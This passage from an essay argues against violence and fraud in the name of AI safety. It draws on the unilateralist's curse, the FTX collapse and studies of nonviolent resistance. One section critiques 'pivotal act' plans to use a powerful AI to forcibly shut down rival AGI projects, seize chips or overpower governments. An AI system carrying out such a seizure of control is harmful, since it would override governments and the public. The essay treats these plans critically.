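Their remaining suggestion is to defer to the group in what one does while believing what one likes, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the curse, because it leaves just one judge. More sensible rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a vote, or to imagine a vote and act only if the majority would approve. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to suspend experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the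 safety risks together, and they held off until a conference the next year settled on guidelines.

Following the law is the easiest of these rules for someone considering a drastic act. He doesn't have to estimate anything or reveal himself to anyone, and the law against killing is clear. But laws can be biased, and they apply only within a country's borders. If every country defers to its own laws, the country most optimistic about a risky technology will be the first to allow it.

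Voting also requires deciding who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to carry out an act only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. A plotter who asks the few people prepared to attack an AI company leaves out nearly everyone who considered an attack and rejected it, as well as the millions of people an attack would affect. Imagining a vote avoids the practical difficulties, but people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

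### When one person can block a good act

The curse is reversed when an act needs everyone's consent, because one person's misjudgement can then block a good act. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Only one giantess refuses, and he stays dead. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes protect a country's interests, but others may come from an honest misjudgement. If ten people must all agree to an act worth +1, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 82%, the same as the chance that at least one of ten wrongly takes an act worth −1 when each can act alone.

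The unilateralist's curse applies to people who block projects as well as to people who start them. An attacker could argue that the AI companies are the unilateralists and that he is only stopping them. The accusation is serious, because if several companies each judge whether a powerful system is safe to build, the most optimistic will build it first, whatever the others think. But where anyone can stop a project by force, the most pessimistic person decides, so he should also show restraint under the principle of conformity.

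He may answer that it's unfair to expect him to defer when the companies won't defer to anybody. The paper describes a similar case, in which four countries agree to vote on a project to cool the climate and a fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues think there may be good reason to deny the fifth country a vote. By that reasoning, the public might fairly exclude a reckless company from a decision about AI, but it wouldn't follow that one attacker should decide instead.

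### The person who acts

Nobody knows how many people have considered violence against AI companies. Suppose 1,000 have, and that an attack would do harm equal to three times the typical error in their estimates of its value. About 999 in 1,000 would reject it on their own judgement, but there would still be a 74% chance that at least one favoured it. So an attacker can come from a community whose members are sincere and reasonable and almost all oppose the attack.

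The unilateralist's curse is the optimizer's curse with people in place of plans, and the two effects add up. If a hundred people each compare ten plans, the group makes 1,000 estimates, and the plan that somebody finally carries out may be the most overrated. On average, the largest of 1,000 independent errors is about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. We therefore learn little from the attacker about what a typical believer thinks, or from his confidence about whether the attack was a good idea.

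In the model, the attacker is the person with the largest error. In reality, most people would need far more than a slightly positive estimate before they hurt anyone, so the person who acts probably combines a high estimate with weak inhibitions. Someone more reluctant may have made a bigger mistake but not acted on it. This makes the attacker even less typical of the people who share his fears.

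Unlike the theory of corrupted hardware, the unilateralist's curse requires no selfish motive or hidden wish for power. A plotter who has looked for bad motives in himself and found none still has to consider that he may be the one whose judgment happens to be mistaken. The danger is greater if people also tend to be optimistic about their own plans, and then even a single judge may be likely to go wrong.

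The plotter can learn something from others' inaction. Suppose that acts of this kind are worth zero on average, that their true values vary as much as people's errors do, and that he values his own plan at +2. Based on that estimate alone, his best guess should be +1, halfway between his estimate and the average. If he then learns that nine other people with independent errors valued the same plan at −1 on average, his best guess should fall to −0.64. He learns less if he knows only that those nine people did nothing, because they may be afraid of prison, or they may follow an injunction against violence and never have made an estimate.

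### Whether the curse has done more good than harm

Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own principle of conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American government study of the Vietnam War, and most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if everyone had followed the principle throughout history, the results might well have been worse. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical blog post, emphasizes this concession.

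The paper offers several replies. People may remember unilateral successes better than failures. Past societies may also have been so deferential that a tendency to act alone brought them closer to the right balance. Ellsberg's case looks different if the public's judgment counts as well as the officials', since many outsiders would probably have approved. The 2013 version adds that the dissidents may have been lucky. If their successes all depended on science and innovation turning out well, those successes amount to one large bet that succeeded rather than many separate ones.

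These replies don't settle whether the world needs more or fewer people who act alone. The objection is much weaker as a defence of violence, because the admired examples are mostly people who published something. Ellsberg gave the public information that let more people take part in judging the war, whereas someone who kills to stop a project takes the decision away from everyone else.

### Critch on developers who plan to save the world by force

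The same doubts apply to people with far more power than a lone attacker. Some people in the AI safety community have argued that the first team to build a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI roughly as capable as humans in all areas, should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. They call this a pivotal act, meaning a single act large enough to move humanity off a dangerous path. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) wrote that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported this, and more who joked about it in ways that were hard to interpret.

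Critch accepts their premises that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world allows other projects to continue after the first safe one, one of them will probably build something deadly. He denies that the first team must therefore attack the others. He thinks the team will probably have AI that can do surprising things well before it has AGI, and can demonstrate it to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in the danger and who could then help regulate AI. He would like humanity to have a way to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan it.

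Critch mainly argues that intending a drastic act does damage long before anyone carries it out. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a plan has no effect until somebody acts. Critch points out that a company planning to destroy its rivals' hardware has to hire people willing to do it. They will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders or trust new colleagues, and once they have a powerful system they will feel pressure to use it before someone stops them. Departing staff will tell rivals about the plan, and the rivals will fear for their safety and hurry to finish first.

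In the comments on the essay, a reader whom Critch calls John doubted that demonstrations would lead to regulation. He argued that governments had seen frightening results from gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and still hadn't banned it. He also thought Critch had shown only that planning a pivotal act has downsides, without comparing them with the difficulty of getting governments to act together. He thought a team acting alone was many times more likely to succeed. About a year later, he wrote that he deserved to lose some credit for his prediction because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work, though he still didn't expect a ban.

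Another reader asked what the team would do the day after destroying everyone's chips. Every government would treat the team as an enemy, and factories would start making new chips. To stop them, the team would have to defeat the world's armies or take over its governments, and the reader didn't think building an AI that could do so safely was obviously easier than persuading governments. This seems to be the best reply to John, who counts the difficulty of the act but leaves out much of what would have to follow it.

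A third reader agreed that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but thought that a good person who happened to gain the power to do so should use it. Such a team would have to weigh the risk that its own AI was unsafe against the risk of waiting for someone else's. The reader asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased in weighing these risks. The theory of corrupted hardware gives a reason, but the unilateralist's curse can lead a team to act wrongly even if none of the teams is biased. If five unbiased teams each evaluate an act whose true value is −1, there is a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead.

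Critch hoped that humanity would prepare an emergency shutdown together. Yudkowsky told him this sounded "obviously impossible in real life" and invited him to get gain-of-function research banned first. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI able to stop all other AGI projects would have to be powerful, so its safety couldn't depend on its being weak. His example of a step that would work was burning all the chips that run AI. Critch wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky meant that developers should plan such a thing. If Yudkowsky did mean that, his position is in some tension with his 2008 essays, because a small group that imposes its will on the world for everyone's good is very close to the revolutionaries he had warned about.

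Two months after his first essay, Critch published a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. It proposes that many states and companies could each contribute part of a large change, such as a more secure internet with built-in devices to shut down rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. These are fair questions, but they apply at least as much to a pivotal act.

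Another reply to the sequel distinguished plans that are unlikely to cause harm from plans under which harm is unlikely to happen. When American regulators restricted Covid tests early in the pandemic, they prevented harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more damage. A slow process that involves many institutions could similarly cause no harm itself and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. It can also suffer from the curse in reverse, because each additional government or company that has to agree makes it more likely that one of them will wrongly refuse.

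## FTX and the warning against naive consequentialism

The best-known test of these ideas is a nonviolent crime, the fraud at FTX. When the company collapsed in November 2022, the AI safety community had to deal with a real offender, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had publicly judged his choices by expected value and had funded some of the community's work.

### The exchange, the collapse and the courts

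FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. Sam Bankman-Fried founded it in 2019 and also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm he had started earlier. He was part of the effective altruism movement and said he was making money to give it away. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation in the movement, introduced him on its podcast as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects (longtermists give special weight to the far future).

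Some of the money went to AI safety. FTX's foundation gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. After the collapse, the centre said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it intended to return it. Alameda also invested $500 million in Anthropic for a stake of almost 14%, according to Financial Times figures in Dagens PS's *Bedragaren satsade kundernas pengar på Anthropic. Förlorade 372 miljarder*. In The Economist's *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts*, an interview from prison in October 2026, Bankman-Fried said he had valued Anthropic partly because it took seriously a duty to do good.

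In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. Bankman-Fried had passed billions of dollars of their money to Alameda, where it went into risky bets, property and political donations. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, as the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Verdict Proceedings* (2023) records. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal* gives the court's figures for the losses: more than $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders.

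Sam Bankman-Fried has always denied stealing. On appeal, he argued that the jury should have heard evidence for his belief that FTX had enough assets to cover withdrawals. Three judges unanimously rejected the appeal on 12 June 2026. They answered that he defrauded customers when he transferred their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (The Spokesman-Review, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*).

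In September 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction and the forfeiture. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) reported that the court would probably decide later in the year whether to hear the case. He has also asked President Trump for a pardon. Trump had said in January that he did not plan to grant one, according to Mediaite's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Fraud Appeal Denied*, and in July the Senate unanimously passed a resolution opposing a pardon. Unless one of these requests succeeds, he should leave prison in 2044. BTC-ECHO's *Krypto-Comeback?* reports that in an interview on 20 November 2026 he said he would then like to earn money to give away again.

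### What he had said about risk

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he was "a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian", and he said he was. Utilitarians are consequentialists who measure outcomes by everyone's total wellbeing, and Jeremy Bentham was the theory's first great advocate. In the same interview, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), Bankman-Fried described this way of thinking as turning things into numbers and deciding which is biggest. He added that the world is messy and that anyone who does this knows they are forgetting an enormous number of factors.

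Bankman-Fried applied the same thinking to money. Most people would take a certain $1 billion over a 10% chance of $15 billion, because they would soon run out of useful things to buy for themselves. A donor who can do as much good with the last dollar as with the first should prefer the gamble, since its expected value is $1.5 billion. He had presented this argument to 80,000 Hours listeners, and a later post, *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, defends the basic point while discussing its limits. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would probably be over-represented among the most successful, and maybe among the least successful too.

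The argument assumes that a donor who loses ends up with nothing and harms nobody else. Suppose that losing also costs other people L billion dollars. The gamble is then worth

(0.1 × 15) − (0.9 × L) billion dollars,

and it beats the certain billion only if L is below about 0.56. FTX's customers alone were short by about $8 billion. Someone might reply that a dollar given to a good charity does more good than a dollar in a trader's account. But even if it did ten times as much good, the limit would rise only to $5.6 billion.

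### Double or nothing at 51%

Cowen also offered Bankman-Fried an imaginary bet, which Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024) reprints. The player has a 51% chance of getting a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of everything disappearing. Cowen asked whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

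Bankman-Fried first wanted to assume that the two Earths would never interact, since people from the first might have settled the second anyway. He also asked how anyone could know these were the real odds. But he was willing to accept the pure hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead end in "an enormously valuable existence". The post *Fermi paradox and the St Petersburg paradox* quotes this reply.

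If one Earth has a value of 1, a single round has an expected value of

(0.51 × 2) + (0.49 × 0) = 1.02,

which is better than not playing. After n rounds the expected value is 1.02ⁿ, while the chance that anything is left is 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds played | Earths after winning every round | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
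| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 in 700,000 | 1.49 |

The expected value rises because a tiny chance of a million Earths outweighs the near-certainty of none. Since another round always has a higher expected value than stopping, someone who cares only about expected value never stops and eventually loses everything, on average in about the second round.

Professional gamblers avoid the problem by staking only part of what they have. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run, a gambler stakes 2% on a 51% bet at even odds. The money doubles only about once every 3,500 rounds, but the gambler never goes broke. In a Twitter thread in December 2020, Bankman-Fried discussed a bet on which the Kelly stake would be about a tenth of a person's money. He said he would stake more like half, because money's value to him rose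 almost in proportion to the amount.

This kind of ruin happens even to a player who knows the odds exactly. The case for an ethical injunction is about people who get the odds wrong, and the two problems make each other worse. If the true chance of winning is 49% and the player thinks it is 51%, that two-point error is enough to make him accept a bet that multiplies his expected value by 0.98 each round, which is a loss even by his own standard.

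Some philosophers would reject the bet by refusing to judge choices by expected value. A commenter on the post *Don't void your pets* imagines someone arguing that refusing such gambles is common sense, and that this is a good reason to favor a decision theory that gives less weight to tiny chances of enormous value. Such a theory might stop a person from betting the Earth, but it wouldn't help him notice that he had misjudged the odds.

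### What people said before and after the collapse

Two months before the collapse, *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (Karnofsky, 2022) warned that effective altruism's central idea, doing as much good as possible, is dangerous unless one is sure of having defined "good" correctly, which nobody is. Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, the movement's other very large funder. He thought the movement mostly avoided trouble because its members had good judgement and disliked extremes, not because its ideas gave them much guidance on avoiding it. He worried that this could be fragile as the movement grew. His first post on FTX, in November 2022, mostly promised considered views later. When he gave them, he said he would keep most of the essay but make its section on avoiding the dangers less reassuring.

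Karnofsky worried about people who pursue the wrong goal, a different problem from the one Yudkowsky raised. A person with perfect judgement about consequences could still do terrible things in pursuit of a badly defined good.

The response that drew most directly on Yudkowsky's 2008 essays came from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, before FTX had filed for bankruptcy. In *We must be very clear*, Hubinger (2022), who described himself as "about as hardcore of a total utilitarian as it is possible to be", called fraud in the service of effective altruism basically unacceptable. His first reason was Yudkowsky's idea that people run on corrupted hardware, which he applied to money as well as power. Even if he were fairly sure that he wasn't fooling himself, he would still worry about the unilateralist's curse unless others could also clearly see that the act was good. He added that people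 are easier to trust if they credibly commit to never committing fraud. He also argued that if FTX did commit fraud, it had probably done more harm than its donations had done good.

Readers challenged each of these points. One founder promised never to commit fraud, and another reader answered that anyone planning a fraud would say the same. A third said that condemning FTX was easy now that it had no more money to give, and asked whether the movement would turn down a few billion dollars if Bankman-Fried made another fortune. A fourth agreed that trust is valuable but asked whether it is worth more than several billion dollars. The best answer was that a person with a small shortfall in a large business can admit it and ask for a rescue, so he rarely has to choose between committing fraud and giving up everything.

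William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the movement and had known Bankman-Fried for years, also made his criticism conditional. In the part of his statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces, he says that if those involved had deceived people and committed fraud, they had entirely abandoned the movement's principles, including integrity and respect for common-sense moral limits. He added that anyone who thinks he is the exception is fooling himself. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument, though MacAskill pointed readers to his own book, *What We Owe the Future*, which warns that naive calculations in favour of doing harm are almost never correct in practice.

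A few months later, when more facts were available, Toby Ord told a conference of effective altruists that it increasingly seemed Bankman-Fried was "that most dangerous of things — a naive utilitarian" (*Reflecting on the Last Year*, Ord 2023). He thought gambling with customers' deposits would have been illegal and immoral even if the gamble had succeeded and every customer had got their money back.

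Ord relied on the history of utilitarianism rather than on Yudkowsky. He said that utilitarian philosophers had warned for more than 200 years against deciding everything by calculating consequences, because doing so leads to worse results. In their view, consequences determine which choice is better, but people should use whatever way of deciding leads to good results, much as in Hare's two-level theory. Ord suggested starting from common-sense morality, since it had survived for thousands of years and a clever new idea might not last a year. He said that people who think they have found an improvement should discuss it with friends and listen to critics. He also argued against maximizing. Given a choice between saving 1, 99 or 100 lives, a strict maximizer treats the difference between 99 and 100 as the important one, because only 100 is the maximum, even though the difference between 1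 and 99 matters far more.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell made a similar distinction in a November 2022 online essay on naive and prudent utilitarianism. A naive utilitarian breaks a rule whenever a rough calculation favours breaking it, while a prudent one knows that such calculations are unreliable and usually follows well-tested rules instead. Chappell holds that utilitarianism itself recommends prudence to fallible people, so someone who commits a crime because of a rough calculation has failed to follow the theory. His prudent utilitarian is close to Yudkowsky's reflective consequentialist, although Yudkowsky wants people to keep certain rules even when their most careful calculation favours breaking them.

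People in these debates did not always mean the same thing by "naive". The EA Forum reference entry *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism* gives two uses. In one, a naive consequentialist tries to calculate the best act every time, instead of adopting the motives that lead to the best acts. In the other, he overlooks indirect or less visible consequences, such as lost trust. He could correct the second mistake with a longer calculation, but he would still be making the first.

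Not everyone in the movement accepted the strongest statements. A commenter on a statement by Rethink Priorities, a research group that had dealings with FTX, objected to prominent people who now said that they "unequivocally condemn all fraud". He agreed that almost all fraud is bad. But he had discussed with some of them whether it is right to lie to Nazi officials to protect people in hiding, and he did not believe they had changed their minds within a month. His complaint has some force, because claiming more certainty than one has in order to look trustworthy is slightly dishonest. An injunction would let a person say that exceptions may exist and still promise not to act on his own belief that he has found one.

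### Whether the philosophy caused the fraud

The strongest evidence that it did comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty. She told the jury that Bankman-Fried had rejected utilitarian justifications for rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal", and thought the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would produce the most good. That is almost exactly what Yudkowsky had warned against. She also recalled him saying he would flip a coin if tails destroyed the world, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. As a cooperating witness, she had a motive to please prosecutors, but her account fits what he had said to Cowen. At sentencing, Judge Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had understood that he was doing wrong and had made "a very bad bet" on his chances of getting away with it, The Spokesman-Review reported.

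Other evidence suggests more ordinary causes. The appeals court said Bankman-Fried used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank", and some of the money went on real estate, which is hard to explain as charity. John Ray, the lawyer who took over the bankrupt company, said he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. FTX money also kept Alameda operating when it was in trouble. Traders with no interest in philosophy have often hidden losses in the hope of winning the money back, as Nick Leeson did at Barings Bank, which collapsed as a result in 1995.

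Bankman-Fried's own explanations don't settle whether his philosophy caused the fraud. He told The Economist that FTX was a legitimate business that suffered a run on the bank, which would mean there was no fraud to explain. Days after the collapse, he messaged the journalist Kelsey Piper that his talk about ethics had been largely a front. He may have meant that he had never cared about doing good, in which case the philosophy was not to blame. But he had earlier told her that people shouldn't do wrong for the greater good, so he may have meant that he had only pretended to respect rules, which would be strong evidence that the philosophy was to blame.

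These explanations are compatible, since Bankman-Fried could have been greedy, careless and utilitarian at once. A theory on which he should break rules when the expected benefits are large enough would be most useful to him when he already wanted to break them. Yudkowsky's theory of corrupted hardware predicts this mixture, so a selfish motive doesn't rule out that utilitarian reasoning contributed. But to show that it did, we would have to know whether he would have taken the money without that reasoning.

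In 2018 about half of Alameda's staff, many of them effective altruists, left after disputes over how Bankman-Fried managed the firm and its risks. Some of them shared his ideas, which suggests that character or judgement explains much of the difference in how they acted. But three of his closest deputies stayed and later pleaded guilty, and at least one of them, Ellison, had belonged to the same movement.

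### How much one case can prove

Suppose one theory says that a utilitarian founder is twice as likely to commit fraud as any other founder, and another says that the philosophy makes no difference. A fraud by a utilitarian founder is twice as probable under the first theory. A person who gave that theory a 20% chance beforehand, with the rest on the second, should now give it

(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 33%.

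That is a real change, but the theory is still less likely than not. To learn more, he would have to compare fraud rates among founders who think this way and founders who don't, and nobody has collected those figures. He would also have to count people who gave away large sums without committing fraud and whom nobody discusses as case studies, such as Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provided most of Open Philanthropy's money.

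In *My updates after FTX*, a member of the effective altruism movement draws mainly those lessons that could have made such a disaster less likely, or for which a single case can be significant evidence. The author still thinks that the typical effective altruist is probably more trustworthy than average, but now assumes that a significant minority is less trustworthy than average, and that the movement needs ways to check on people in influential positions. This seems about right, because one case is enough to show that stated devotion to a good cause doesn't guarantee honesty, though not that a philosophy makes people dishonest.

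The case is also weaker evidence that fraud backfires than it first appears. Hubinger's judgement that FTX did more harm than good was reasonable in 2022. Since then, most customers have received all or nearly all of what they were owed, valued at November 2022 prices. The bankrupt company sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion in 2024. According to Dagens PS, they might have been worth about $37 billion by November 2026. Bankman-Fried uses such gains to argue that he could have repaid everyone with more time.

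Bankman-Fried didn't have more time, because customers wanted their money that week, and the rise in the shares does nothing for people who went years without their savings. But a person who rejects fraud only because it ended badly for FTX would have to reconsider each time the share price went up. Under an injunction, the later price is irrelevant, since nobody could have known it when the money was moving to Alameda.

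### The charge that "naive consequentialism" stops people thinking

By 2025, "naive consequentialism" had become a standard reply to anyone in the community who suggested breaking a moral rule for a good cause. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche*, posted on the forum LessWrong that October, argues that people use the phrase to avoid considering the suggestion. It criticizes Yudkowsky's argument that people should distrust any justification they find for breaking a rule.

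The post objects that people also have biases in favour of keeping rules. It gives the example of someone who expects AI to cause extinction and whose public warnings have failed. A friend persuades him that the best way to slow AI down is to write eye-catching articles about its water and electricity use, although he finds the arguments in them unconvincing. He prides himself on his honesty, so writing them would destroy his self-image. It would also bring him no power, and other people would judge him more harshly for misleading them than for staying quiet. The post concludes that he is probably biased against the plan, so he can't reject it just by saying that people are biased in favour of breaking rules.

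This is a good criticism of how people use the phrase. In terms of the earlier calculation about violence, a reluctant person should raise fewer false alarms than an eager one, and misleading articles that do more good than harm are presumably much more common than killings that do. The argument from bias is therefore weak when a reluctant person is dishonest in a minor way, and opposing the articles requires another reason, such as the damage to his credibility when he warns about extinction.

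The post is less convincing about serious crimes, and it partly concedes this by accepting that a person who wanted to assassinate the president and take his place should doubt his own motives. Reluctance also stops protecting people once it fades. Bankman-Fried presumably cared about his reputation for honesty, since his business depended on it, but he committed fraud anyway.

Calling an argument "naive" doesn't refute it. A critic should be able to name a consequence the other person left out or explain why that person's estimate can't be trusted. But an injunction lets people debate this for as long as they like, while forbidding them to commit the crime even if they think they have won the debate.

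### From fraud to violence

The FTX case most closely resembles drastic action for AI safety in its reasoning. A donor who takes deposits because the money could save many lives and a plotter who attacks a company because the attack could save humanity both accept a definite wrong for the sake of a very large but uncertain good. Both also have to hide the plan from the people most likely to find the mistake in it. In November 2022, one of Hubinger's readers warned that as long as senior people in the movement persuade others that the fate of humanity is at stake, some of those people will break more rules, and that clear statements about fraud won't prevent it.

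The comparison with FTX is weaker on motive. Fraud made Bankman-Fried richer and more influential, so the theory of corrupted hardware fits him easily. The motives of an attacker who expects to go to prison need a different explanation, such as a wish for significance or attachment to a belief, and the FTX case provides no evidence for either.

Fraud is also easier to slide into than killing. Bankman-Fried has described the transfers to Alameda as a loan, and a person can take such a loan while sincerely meaning to repay it, then take a larger one to cover the first. He may never have to admit to himself that he is stealing. Someone planning to kill usually knows it, so a plain rule has a better chance of stopping him. For the same reason, far fewer people overcome their reluctance to kill than their reluctance to move money between accounts, so one man's misuse of deposits is weak evidence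 of how often people overcome their scruples about killing.

The case against violence is stronger than the case against fraud because the harm from violence is harder to repair. FTX's customers waited years and missed the rise in cryptocurrency prices, but most got back the dollar value of what they had lost. An attacker who learns he was wrong cannot compensate the people he killed.

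## The separate claim that violence would not work

Someone who trusts his own judgement completely may still reject violence because he expects it to fail. Yudkowsky makes that case in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he published after the April 2026 attack at Sam Altman's home. He argues from how the AI industry works and how the public reacts to violence, so a reader can agree with him without accepting anything in the 2008 essays.

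### Why one attack would not stop AI

Yudkowsky starts by arguing that a country can't protect its citizens by banning superintelligent AI only at home, because a system built abroad could kill them just as easily. He gave this answer when some people asked his opinion of a proposed national ban on new data centres. They later added a rule to the proposal against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations.

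Yudkowsky then argues that nobody in the industry is indispensable. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would fire and replace him. If Google's founders gave up AI research altogether, the researchers would move to other companies, and Nvidia would still sell every chip it could make. AI researchers often say that quitting would achieve nothing because others would take their places, and Yudkowsky agrees, whether or not that excuses them.

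Campaigners for other causes can often win part of what they want. If they stop one coal-fired power station, a little less carbon dioxide enters the air. Yudkowsky thinks that stopping 5% of AI research would save nobody, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. If superintelligence is ten years away and progress is proportional to the amount of research, losing 5% of the research adds about six months. If progress rises only with the square root of the amount, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, the loss adds about three months. Other companies would then hire the idle researchers, which would shorten the delay further.

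His best-known example is a parent whose child may have terminal cancer. He asks how certain the parent has to be of the diagnosis before starting to kill puppies. It makes no difference whether the probability is 10% or 99.9%, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. He is replying directly to the taunt that anyone who really believed in extinction would turn to violence. If the crime in the earlier calculation doesn't reduce the risk, the expected number of lives saved is zero instead of 800,000, however likely extinction is.

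One of his readers thought the example would not persuade the people who most needed to hear it, because nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, whereas an attacker thinks his victim is helping to cause the disaster. The reader suggested imagining a father who attacks cigarette smokers to stop his daughter's cancer from coming back. Smoking does cause cancer, but hurting smokers does nothing for his daughter.

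Yudkowsky also compares AI with nuclear weapons. After 1945 many people expected that if every country acquired the bomb, someone would eventually use it and their families would die. They responded by building an international system to limit the spread of the weapons, rather than by attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity. The United States and the Soviet Union both cooperated with much of that system.

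The comparison shows that people can sincerely fear a catastrophe without turning to violence, but it is less reassuring about whether laws will come in time. Another reader pointed out that governments agreed to the first nuclear test ban in 1963, after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and the Cuban missile crisis had nearly started a war. If governments respond only after a disaster, and the first AI disaster kills everyone, a ban will come too late. This objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, because a useless act is still useless when the alternatives are also likely to fail, though that may not comfort a frightened person much.

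### How violence could raise the risk

Yudkowsky mainly argues that violence is futile, while *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that it would make extinction more likely. According to the essay, company leaders who feared for their lives would hurry to finish their systems instead of pausing. Companies could cite security to justify cancelling outside audits and weakening protection for whistleblowers. Colleagues would start to see employees who had doubts about safety as a possible threat, and the most cautious employees might leave. Governments could hand decisions about AI to defence agencies, which work in secret.

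The essay also predicts that China, whose government does not tolerate violence by private groups, would stop dealing with any movement linked to such violence. That would remove what may be the only route to an agreement between the United States and China. Even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 98% therefore has something to lose. The essay adds that violence might raise the chance of outcomes worse than extinction, in which people suffer on a vast scale.

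A person who thinks extinction is nearly certain can apply this to his own forecast by asking where the remaining chance of survival comes from. If he gives humanity a 2% chance, he probably expects it to come from a treaty, a change of heart at the companies or a technical discovery by people who can still work in the open, not from a private attack. Violence would make each of those three less likely.

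An attack could be too small to affect the industry and still ruin the industry's opponents, though there is some tension between the two claims. Companies can replace people and equipment, but a movement can't easily regain the public's trust. Yudkowsky says that violence has already harmed his cause. He may be right, but he doesn't measure the damage.

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* gives no measurements either, and it describes most of its predictions only as "likely". A reader complained that people who support terrorism won't come forward to correct a post like this, so any mistakes in it will spread unchallenged. The author accepted the point and said that two AI systems had checked the essay for errors. One had suggested including the strongest case for violence, but the author left it out for fear that someone would quote it out of context. That is understandable, but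 readers can learn little from the essay about how well its predictions stand up to criticism.

### What studies of resistance campaigns found

Yudkowsky writes that statistics show nonviolent movements are more successful, especially in countries with functioning police. He doesn't name a study, and several readers asked for one. The best-known research is by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth. In their 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, they noted that most of their colleagues assumed opposition movements chose violence because it worked better. Chenoweth had started with the same expectation, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019).

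Stephan and Chenoweth spent two years collecting data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or free a territory. In a short account of the results, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2009), they reported that 53% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones.

Their explanation is that far more people will join a strike or a march than an armed group, because striking or marching is less dangerous and fewer people object to it morally. A large and varied movement is also more likely to win over people the government depends on. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, gives the example of Serbia in 2000, when security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. That article extends the data to 628 campaigns up to 2019 and counts a campaign as successful only if it overthrew the government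 or won independence within a year of its peak. Among the 565 campaigns that had ended, the results were as follows.

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Both methods have become less effective. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded. Chenoweth and Shay's *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns* (2022), based on a different version of the data, dates the decline in nonviolent success to 2001. Chenoweth mainly attributes the decline to changes in the movements themselves. The average nonviolent campaign drew 2.7% of a country's population at its peak in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010, and organisers now rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them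 into violence. Chenoweth has also suggested that more of the mostly peaceful movements now include people who fight in the streets or destroy property (Waging Nonviolence, 2017).

A government that sends agents to provoke violence presumably expects to benefit from it. Yudkowsky makes a similar inference about supporters of faster AI development who taunt their opponents for being peaceful. He says they would fear violence rather than encourage it if they thought it would slow AI down. The inference is shrewd, though the taunters may not have thought about it so carefully. One reader said that a post quoted in the discussion was a joke.

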